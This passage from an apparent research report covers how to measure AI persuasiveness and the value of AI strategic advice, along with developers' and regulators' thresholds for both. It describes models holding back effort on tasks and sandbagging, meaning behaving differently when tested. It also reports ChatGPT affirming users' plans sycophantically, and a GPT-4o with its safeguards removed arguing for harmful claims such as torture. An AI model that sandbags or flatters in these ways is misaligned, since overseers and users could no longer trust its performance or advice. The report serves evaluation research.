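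A model can also comply with a request to persuade but hedge its arguments. When GPT-5.2 rated the conversations from 1 to 5 for different tactics, each extra point for hedging was associated with 0.12 points less opinion change on the five-point agreement scale, and each extra point for challenging or rebutting the participant with 0.33 points less. Neither association shows cause and effect. For example, a model has more to rebut when the participant is already resisting. To test whether hedging weakens persuasion, the tram campaign could tell a random half of its chatbots not to volunteer drawbacks.

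Concessions are harder to count, since a good persuader may grant a small point to win a larger one. Coders should record both whether the model ever agreed with an objection and whether it still recommended a yes vote at the end. They should not know how much each voter's opinion changed, or they may see weakness wherever persuasion failed.

Testing a model with new instructions can show whether it lacks the ability to persuade, which is rarely clear from transcripts. Velez and colleagues found that their hidden instruction had little effect. They could rule out inability because they had also run a survey experiment in which the same two models argued openly about basic income. In that experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 moved opinions by 0.56 standard deviations and Claude Sonnet 5 by 0.82.

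To check whether voters' views on the tram are fixed, the campaign could run the same chatbot on another local question, such as a library tax. If the chatbot changes opinions there, it can persuade people, though the library may be easier to defend. The campaign could also have a human canvasser discuss the tram with voters in the same chat window. If neither the canvasser nor the chatbot changes opinions on the tram, fixed views are a more likely explanation than a weak chatbot.

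### Whether people believe the source

Knowing that a message comes from AI does not seem to weaken it much. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which researchers labelled policy messages as written by either AI or a human expert. Most people believed the labels, but the labels did not affect how much the messages changed their views.

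People do react to hearing that the AI favours the other party. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested this on 2,144 Americans in December 2025 and January 2026. Each participant held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and GPT-4.1 tried to correct it in three rounds of messages. Before the conversation, a random quarter of participants read that the model's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Another quarter read a stronger version, which also used facts and a photograph to link OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to that party. A third group read that AI can be biased although developers try to prevent it, and the control group read nothing.

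Agreement with the mistaken belief, on a scale from 0 to 4, fell by 1.20 points in the control group, 0.93 after the lighter partisan warning and 0.86 after the stronger one. The fall was thus 28% smaller (16% to 40%) with the stronger warning than in the control group. Both partisan warnings weakened persuasion significantly more than the general message about bias did. Among people who had held the belief strongly, the stronger warning reduced the share who abandoned it from 34% to 22%.

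People who read the stronger warning wrote more to the model and argued back more. A chatbot that voters distrust may therefore face more objections, so any tendency to give in would do more to weaken its persuasion.

A warning can reduce a model's persuasive effect without mentioning a party. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told people that developers or users can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. In one experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing with GPT-4.1. In the other, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Across both experiments, warnings reduced opinion change by an estimated 48% (37% to 60%). Adding which side the model would argue had no detectable further effect. General trust in AI fell by less than one point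 on a 100-point scale, a drop that could be due to chance.

The size of the reduction depends on how the researchers combined the results. In points rather than percentages, warnings reduced opinion change by an average of 2.1, and people who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4, which implies a reduction of about a quarter. This ratio is rough because the two averages weight the experiments differently. Neither study had a group that discussed something unrelated, so some of the movement without a warning may have been ordinary variation in how people answer the same question twice. If so, the warnings removed a larger share of the real persuasion than these percentages suggest.

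Longer lessons can also work. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that an exercise of the same name, in which people spend about 15 minutes playing the part of a model in training, made them less susceptible to AI persuasion. Neither their self-reported knowledge of AI nor their trust in it explained the effect.

Participants in most persuasion experiments got no such warning, and those in the election experiments were even told that the AI was neutral. Once the public is familiar with persuasive chatbots, a tram chatbot that would now move opinions by 10 points might move them by only 5 to 7. This is a rough guess, because the participants who were warned read the warning just before the conversation, and something a voter learned months earlier may have less effect. The tram's opponents could easily remind voters by telling them who built the chatbot.

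Such reminders can also keep people from accepting accurate information. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the model was correcting mistakes and had instructions to be truthful, so the people it failed to persuade kept beliefs that economists reject.

### Drawing out a model's full ability

Elicitation means trying to find the best performance a model can give. An ordinary test shows only that a model can do at least as well as it did. If a public chatbot refuses to write tram propaganda, that reflects how its developer trained it. Someone with an open model of similar ability could retrain that model to comply.

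Retraining can also make a compliant model more persuasive. Without the reward modelling that Hackenburg and colleagues added, a test of the small open model would have underestimated its eventual persuasive effect by a third.

Models can also do worse on some tasks without refusing or saying so. The compliance rate doesn't capture this, because the model appears to cooperate. One check is to give the model two tasks of similar difficulty, such as arguing for the tram and arguing for a new recycling scheme, and have graders compare the results without knowing the purpose of the test. A large gap with no obvious explanation suggests that the model is holding back on the weaker one. Testers can then train it briefly on a few strong examples. If its performance jumps, it probably had the ability already, since a few examples can teach it little.

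No amount of elicitation proves that a model has reached its limit, so testers should report which methods they tried and how much effort they spent. How much elicitation a test needs depends on the decision it will inform. A campaign that will use a commercial chatbot as sold needs to know how well that product persuades, while someone worried about a determined group misusing an open model needs to know how well the model persuades after tuning.

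### How much weight people give AI advice

Persuasion matters to a chief executive when it changes a decision. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI advice changed the decisions of 400 South Korean employees who manage their own workplace pension investments. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension among 11 products, saw one of two AI recommendations, and could then revise the allocation. The recommendation from GPT-4 Turbo was riskier than the one from GPT-4o. Both models date from around spring 2024, when the experiment took place.

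If everyone had copied the advice, the two groups' portfolios would have differed as much as the recommendations did. The actual difference was 37% as large. About 81% of participants revised their portfolios, on average making roughly half the suggested change. The advice changed how much risk people took but did not detectably improve their returns for a given level of risk.

Other estimates are similar. Ozturk Birim and colleagues cite research finding that managers give algorithmic advice 25% to 30% of the weight in their final decisions. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) found that, in a forecasting game with 69 people, participants with advice from two AI sources still gave about a third of the weight to their own first forecast. When getting advice from a personal assistant took an extra step, some people did not ask for it and others tried but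 failed.

Giving advice partial weight can be sensible. If a person's errors and a model's errors are unrelated, putting 37% of the weight on the model is right when the model's typical error is about 30% larger than the person's. That weight is too low when the model is more accurate than the person.

Giving a model's forecast only partial weight can also leave a yes-or-no decision unchanged. Suppose the chief executive expects the factory to sell 100,000 units a year, the model correctly forecasts 60,000, and the factory needs 80,000 to break even. If the executive gives the model's forecast 37% of the weight, the new estimate is 85,200, and the executive still builds the factory.

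The model could prevent this by forecasting fewer than 46,000. In Liu and Sinchaisri's mathematical model, an adviser who expects a decision-maker to cling to a first estimate gets closest to the desired result by overshooting in the other direction. But this makes the advice less accurate, and an executive who trusted it completely would end up with a forecast far too low.

Better reasons might work instead, but the evidence is mixed. Choi and colleagues added a short explanation to half of the recommendations and found no detectable difference in how closely people followed them. Akbulut and colleagues describe another study in which people rarely adopted moral advice that came with bad justifications. So bad reasons may put people off, even if a brief, reasonable explanation adds little to a recommendation.

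### When the model gives in and the person does not

Tests of whether models can talk people out of a decision have used much smaller decisions than one about a factory. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some not at all.

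When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the full £97 to the charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it suggested an amount about 64% of the time, and its average suggestion was only £37, almost the same as the human advisers'. It affirmed the participant's plans in 87% of conversations and never openly challenged them.

People rated the model as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers, but it did not make them more generous. They gave £25.80 on average after talking to it, compared with £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. These differences could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the model's effect compared with no advice runs from about −£10 to £1, so a useful increase is unlikely.

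There was no right answer, and the researchers had not told the model to raise donations. Advice that adjusts to what people want to do with their own money may be good. But in the factory case, the chief executive's enthusiasm does not change how many units customers will buy.

Models can still move people who lean the wrong way, as ordinary chatbots did in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. The gap between people with opposite leanings narrowed more when the model raised a larger share of opposing arguments, although the researchers did not randomise that share.

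The losses from sycophancy and weak persuasion multiply. In the earlier example, a chief executive who always followed a candid model made 15 more right decisions per 100. Suppose again that the model gives in on a third of their disagreements, and the executive follows it in only 40% of the rest.

| | Executive always follows the model's final advice | Executive follows it in 40% of remaining disagreements |
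|---|---|---|
| Model never gives in | 15 | 6 |
| Model gives in on a third | 10 | 4 |

*Extra right decisions per 100. Invented figures.*

The model withholds some objections out of sycophancy, and most of those it does raise fail to change the executive's mind because it persuades weakly. Making the model candid would raise the gain only from 4 decisions to 6, unless the executive also became more willing to listen.

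### A persuasive adviser that is wrong

Greater persuasiveness makes a bad adviser more harmful. Suppose the model is right in 50 of 100 decisions, the chief executive is right in 60, and their mistakes are unrelated. The model could correct 20 of the executive's mistakes but spoil 30 right choices. Executives who follow it in 40% of their disagreements make four fewer right decisions than they would alone, and those who follow it in 90% make nine fewer. Persuasiveness therefore counts as uplift for an adviser only if the model is right more often than the executive when they disagree.

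People are poor at detecting a bad adviser unless they are told the correct answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. Some were given a chatbot that always argued for the right answer, and others were given one that always argued for the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, they followed the unreliable chatbot 48% of the time, no less often than the reliable one.

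*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to AI advice were less willing to withhold judgement, even when the advice was wrong and they earned money for accuracy. For a chief executive, "I don't know" might be the right answer and a reason to commission a market study before building.

The factory's results will arrive years too late to help the chief executive spot a bad adviser. The company could provide earlier feedback by having the executive consult the model on past decisions at other firms and then learn how each one turned out. These would have to be decisions whose outcomes the model could not look up and could not have learned in training. If each decision had two options and the model picked the right one three-quarters of the time, 30 decisions would give about an 80% chance of showing that it does better than guessing.

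## Tests without human subjects and the thresholds set by developers and regulators

An experiment that measures persuasion on thousands of people takes weeks to prepare and run, and a field experiment takes months. The 19-model study finished testing in May 2025 and appeared in *Science* that December. By then, several of the models had successors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for deciding which models need extra safeguards before release, cites faster releases as a reason to rely on automatic tests, checked occasionally by slower investigations. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that its automatic test takes about ten minutes on a commercial model.

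Developers also need to test unfinished models. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI, calls for light, possibly automated tests after every stage of post-training and each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles. Recruiting thousands of voters that often would be impractical. Automated tests can also cover topics too dangerous to try on people, such as recruitment to a terrorist group.

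### Models as listeners and judges

In a fully simulated test, one model argues and another plays the listener. Testers score either the change in the listener's stated belief or its behavior. Kowal and colleagues describe two such tests by OpenAI. In MakeMePay, one model tries to get another to donate money, and in MakeMeSay, it tries to get the other model to say a keyword.

A simulated listener may give in for reasons that would not persuade a real voter. For example, commercial models often gave in when an AI user kept arguing for false claims. If a simulated voter gives in to almost everyone, all persuaders score near the maximum and the test cannot separate them. Moore and colleagues also found that the choice of listener changed which persuader ranked first.

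A cheaper test has a model rate how persuasive a tram leaflet is, or pick the more persuasive of two. Kowal and colleagues report that attempts to match models' judgements to people's have had limited success. People's own ratings are a poor guide to persuasion, so developers should instead compare the model's scores with measured changes in opinion.

AI judges are especially poor at making fine distinctions. Kowal and colleagues told models to argue at different intensities and asked GPT-4o to identify the intensity of each message. For messages written by GPT-4o itself, the judge was right 86% of the time on the coarsest scale but only 2% of the time on a scale with 100 levels, where guessing would score 1%. It also chose some values, such as 85, far too often, so a rating of 85 out of 100 is much less precise than it looks. Some of the error may come from the model writing the messages,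 which probably cannot argue at intensity 62 and 65 in recognisably different ways.

### Testing whether a model will try

Kowal and colleagues designed the Attempt to Persuade Eval to measure whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of whether it succeeds. The tester instructs the model to argue for one of 600 statements, on topics ranging from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and violent crimes. GPT-4o plays a user who disagrees. Over three rounds, GPT-4o also judges whether each of the model's messages is an attempt to persuade, while a smaller model identifies refusals.

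All the models, which dated from 2024 and 2025, tried to persuade on the harmless subjects. GPT-4o also tried on 59 of 100 statements that almost anyone would consider harmful, such as ones encouraging torture, but it always refused when the researchers asked for direct help with the same acts. After they retrained it to remove its safeguards, it tried to persuade on at least 93% of the statements in each harmful category.

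To check the judge, three researchers labelled a sample of messages. The judge matched the researchers' majority label on 84% of them. Agreement by chance would have been about 53%, so Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that the judge achieved, was 0.66. Agreement would probably be higher on an ordinary set of conversations, because the sample left out refusals, which are easy to label, and included extra examples of the rare messages that made no attempt.

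The results also depend on which models act as the judge and the listener. Five judges scoring the same conversations put GPT-4o's attempt rate on harmful subjects between 56% and 65%. Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the listener reduced the persuader's refusals from 28% to 19%. A developer comparing two models should therefore use the same listener and judge for both.

This test is useful for checking safeguards, but the tram campaign would learn very little from it, because almost any model will argue about local transport when told to. It also doesn't cover a voter who asks an assistant about the tram. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) adapts the test to that situation by removing the instruction to persuade. Without that instruction, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, made no attempts to persuade on the clearly harmful subjects. Steering the model's internal activity towards an evil,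 sycophantic or hallucinating character made little difference overall.

### Why models are poor stand-ins for voters

Testers often create simulated voters by telling a model which party or side it supports. In *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the answers by asking six small open models how likely they were to endorse 7,730 tweets about the war in Ukraine. Half the tweets used slogans, name-calling, loaded language or appeals to fear.

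| Instruction to the model | Tweets without these techniques | Tweets with them |
|---|---|---|
| Typical social media user | 2.92 | 2.10 |
| Left-leaning user | 3.36 | 2.41 |
| Right-leaning user | 3.43 | 3.43 |

*Average likelihood of endorsing a tweet, from 1 to 5.*

The gap between the left-leaning and right-leaning versions was 0.08 points for ordinary tweets and 1.02 for tweets with persuasion techniques. For news articles, the increase was smaller, from 0.24 to 0.52. A campaign that tested an emotional tram leaflet on such voters could conclude that the leaflet would split the city along party lines, when much of the split came from the labels.

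Antelmi and colleagues measured endorsement rather than changes of opinion, and had no human group for comparison. Real partisans might also divide over loaded language, so the experiment shows how strongly a label changes the models' answers but not how far those answers are from people's. The models had four to nine billion parameters, and larger ones may simulate voters better. Antelmi and colleagues also cite earlier research in which simulated answers varied less than people's, so a thousand simulated voters may provide much less information than a thousand real ones.

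The best evidence for simulating human subjects is GPT-4's success at predicting the results of survey experiments. But the persuasive effects of two frontier models arguing for the same tram proposal may differ by only a point or two, and a difference that small is harder to predict.

### Checking an automatic test against human trials

To validate an automatic test, a developer can run it on models that human trials have already ranked. Each model should argue about the same issues, with the same instructions, as in the human trials. The developer then calculates the rank correlation between the test's ranking and the ranking from the human trials.

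A useless test can rank a few models correctly by luck. If it orders four models at random, it has a 1 in 24 chance of getting the order exactly right, and a 1 in 6 chance of getting it either exactly right or wrong by only one swap of neighbours. Each experiment in the seven-model comparison had only four models, so the 19-model study is a stronger check.

Errors in the human results also limit the correlation. Suppose the models' true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, and the human trial measures each with a standard error of 1.5 points. Then even a perfect automatic test would correlate with the human results at only about 0.8 (the square root of 4/6.25), and a developer who required 0.9 would probably reject it.

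A test can also rank models correctly just because newer models are better at most things, so it should predict their ranking in human studies better than their release dates do. A harder check is whether the test detects changes within one model. For example, instructing GPT-5 to rely on information nearly halved its effect on people, and a valid test should reproduce that drop.

A test used for a threshold must predict the size of effects accurately, as well as their order. GPT-4's predictions for survey experiments were about twice as large as the real effects, so they would have reached a 10-point threshold when the true effect was about 5 points. The developer can correct for this, but must then check the correction on other models and should repeat the check with each new generation. OpenAI lists "sandbagging", in which a model behaves differently in tests than in real use, as a risk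 that needs more research. A model that recognises that a voter is simulated might argue less forcefully than it would with a real one.

### OpenAI's removal of persuasion

OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy in the first version of its framework, grading each from "low" to "critical". It dropped persuasion in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company would no longer specifically evaluate models for persuasion, although recent models had already reached "medium".

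OpenAI said the framework now covers only severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. To be tracked, a risk must also be plausible, measurable, impossible to realise with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of its risks need society-wide solutions. The company said it would handle persuasion risks through its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and by investigating misuse.

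Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over the new framework and that some critics highlighted the removal of persuasion. Under OpenAI's definition, a manipulated election would count as catastrophic only if it led to mass casualties or enormous economic damage, so the definition largely determined whether persuasion would be included. Keeping a list of catastrophic risks short is reasonable, but OpenAI could have removed persuasion and still published regular measurements of whether new models were becoming more persuasive.

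OpenAI has since brought manipulation back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework includes election interference among its systemic risks. OpenAI sets capability tiers for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring can uncover a network of fake accounts, but without a comparison group it cannot show how many opinions those accounts changed.

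### Google's and Anthropic's thresholds

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially" change what people believe and do by interacting with them in certain high-stakes settings. These changes must also be reasonably likely to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google calls the level exploratory and may change it substantially.

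"Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. That fixed baseline prevents risk from building up unnoticed through small steps. But when Google decides whether to release a model that has reached the level, it may also consider which similar models are already public and how well their developers protect them. So if another company has already released a persuasive model, Google could more easily justify releasing its own.

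Google also sets lower "alert thresholds" to flag when a model may reach the critical level before its next full assessment. The framework does not specify how large a change in belief counts as substantial or which contexts count as high-stakes.

Google told Axios in 2025 that its new evaluations included human participants, so it has not relied only on automatic tests. A study by Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigned people to a baseline without AI, explicit steering by a model, or non-explicit steering. The researchers measured behaviour, as well as attitudes before and after, and reported separately how often the model tried to manipulate people and how well those attempts worked. The group without AI provides the comparison that the framework's wording requires.

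Anthropic's voluntary safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has no threshold for persuasion. Its thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic also has a framework for complying with legal requirements. It did not list manipulation among the framework's risks when it described the framework in December 2025, but it listed harmful manipulation by July 2026. Anthropic studies election integrity separately.

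### European and British work

Developers of the most advanced models can use the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to comply with the EU's AI Act. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) quotes the code's requirement that signatories set clear and measurable thresholds for each systemic risk they identify. OpenAI summarises in its governance framework how it meets the code, but a category without tiers appears to fall short of that requirement.

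METR based its template mainly on the code. A developer that followed the template would always assess harmful manipulation, including attempts to influence "high-stakes decision-makers". It would also define at least one tier beyond its models' current abilities and, with some exceptions, fully reassess its most capable models every six months. METR does not endorse the template as sufficient to make models safe.

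The UK AI Security Institute has mainly contributed measurements. Besides the 19-model study, which measures how persuasive models can be, it published a large study in September 2025 of how people use AI to find political information. A regulator setting a threshold would need both kinds of evidence.

### Whether strategic decisions need a threshold

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have no threshold for how much a model improves strategic decisions. Anthropic comes closest with its threshold for AI that could automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of top research teams. It set this threshold partly because fast progress in fields such as energy and weapons could disrupt the global balance of power. But a model that helped a government choose when to negotiate or attack would not reach the threshold unless it also accelerated research. METR's category of manipulation covers an AI that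 misleads a leader, but not one that gives the leader excellent advice.

The main argument for a threshold is that such advice could concentrate power. A government or company with sole use of a model that judged strategy much better than its rivals' advisers could win a series of contests, using each victory to prepare for the next. Its leader would also depend less on experienced officials, who might refuse to help with an illegal plan. METR's August 2025 draft listed concentration of power as an example of a risk to review, though the corresponding passage in the November draft gives no examples. Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers restrict what their own staff, including the chief executive, can do with it. The same precaution would make sense for a private model with exceptional strategic judgement.

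A threshold for strategic uplift would be hard to justify under OpenAI's criteria. Researchers cannot yet measure this uplift well, because most tests score forecasts or simulated companies. The harm would usually be gradual and indirect, and better decisions are mostly beneficial. If developers responded to a threshold by refusing to give strategic advice, a small manufacturer would lose help that a large state could get by building its own model. If everyone can use the same model, its advice may not favour anyone in particular.

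These objections are stronger against restricting strategic advice than against measuring how much it helps. A developer could test for strategic uplift and publish the results without limiting ordinary use. If a model crossed the threshold, it could instead trigger rules about unequal access, such as a requirement to disclose who has pre-release access.

### What a usable threshold would state

When a threshold uses a word such as "substantial", the developer has to decide after a test whether a model has crossed it. Existing thresholds for other risks are more specific. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons specifies the user (a novice with basic technical training), the task (creating a known threat) and the comparison (unlimited access to the tools of 2021). Anthropic's threshold for AI research includes a specific size of effect, a doubling in the rate of progress. A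 threshold for persuasion or strategy could specify the user, task, comparison and size of effect.

| Element | Persuasion | Strategic decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Discuss a ballot measure with voters by text | Judge the results of large investments |
| User | A campaign with ordinary commercial access | Experienced executives |
| Comparison | A leaflet sent to the same voters | The same colleagues and consultants, without AI |
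| Outcome | Support one month later | Correct judgements |
| Smallest effect that matters | 2 percentage points more than the leaflet | 10 more correct per 100 |
| Repeat the test within | Four months | Six months |

*Illustrative values.*

The smallest effect that counts should follow from the harm or benefit at stake. Suppose a regulator wants a warning before a chatbot could move an extra 1% of all votes. To move that many, the chatbot would need a lasting effect 2 percentage points larger than the leaflet's if half of all voters talked to it, or 10 points larger if one in ten did. At the 0.9% response rate in Wisconsin, even winning over everyone who replied would not be enough. Whoever sets a persuasion threshold therefore has to state what share of voters they assume the chatbot will reach, and the developer has to check that assumption after release. This supports OpenAI's case for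 monitoring, but as an addition to testing.

The threshold also needs a rule for uncertain results. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had. In the tram example, that rule would clear a chatbot only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its advantage over the leaflet lay below 2 points. If the chatbot had no advantage, a trial would need about 9,400 people per group for an 80% chance of clearing it, or about 2,400 if people's first answers explained three-quarters of the variation in their final ones. In a smaller trial, such a chatbot would more often count as having crossed the threshold.

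The closer a model came to the threshold, the earlier the deadline for repeating the test should be. Between August 2024 and March 2025, GPT-4o's persuasive effect rose by 3.5 points on the agreement scale, or about half a point a month. At that rate, the successor to a model that tested 2 points below a threshold on the same scale could exceed it within four months. Automatic tests of each new version could move the human trial earlier, but should not delay it.
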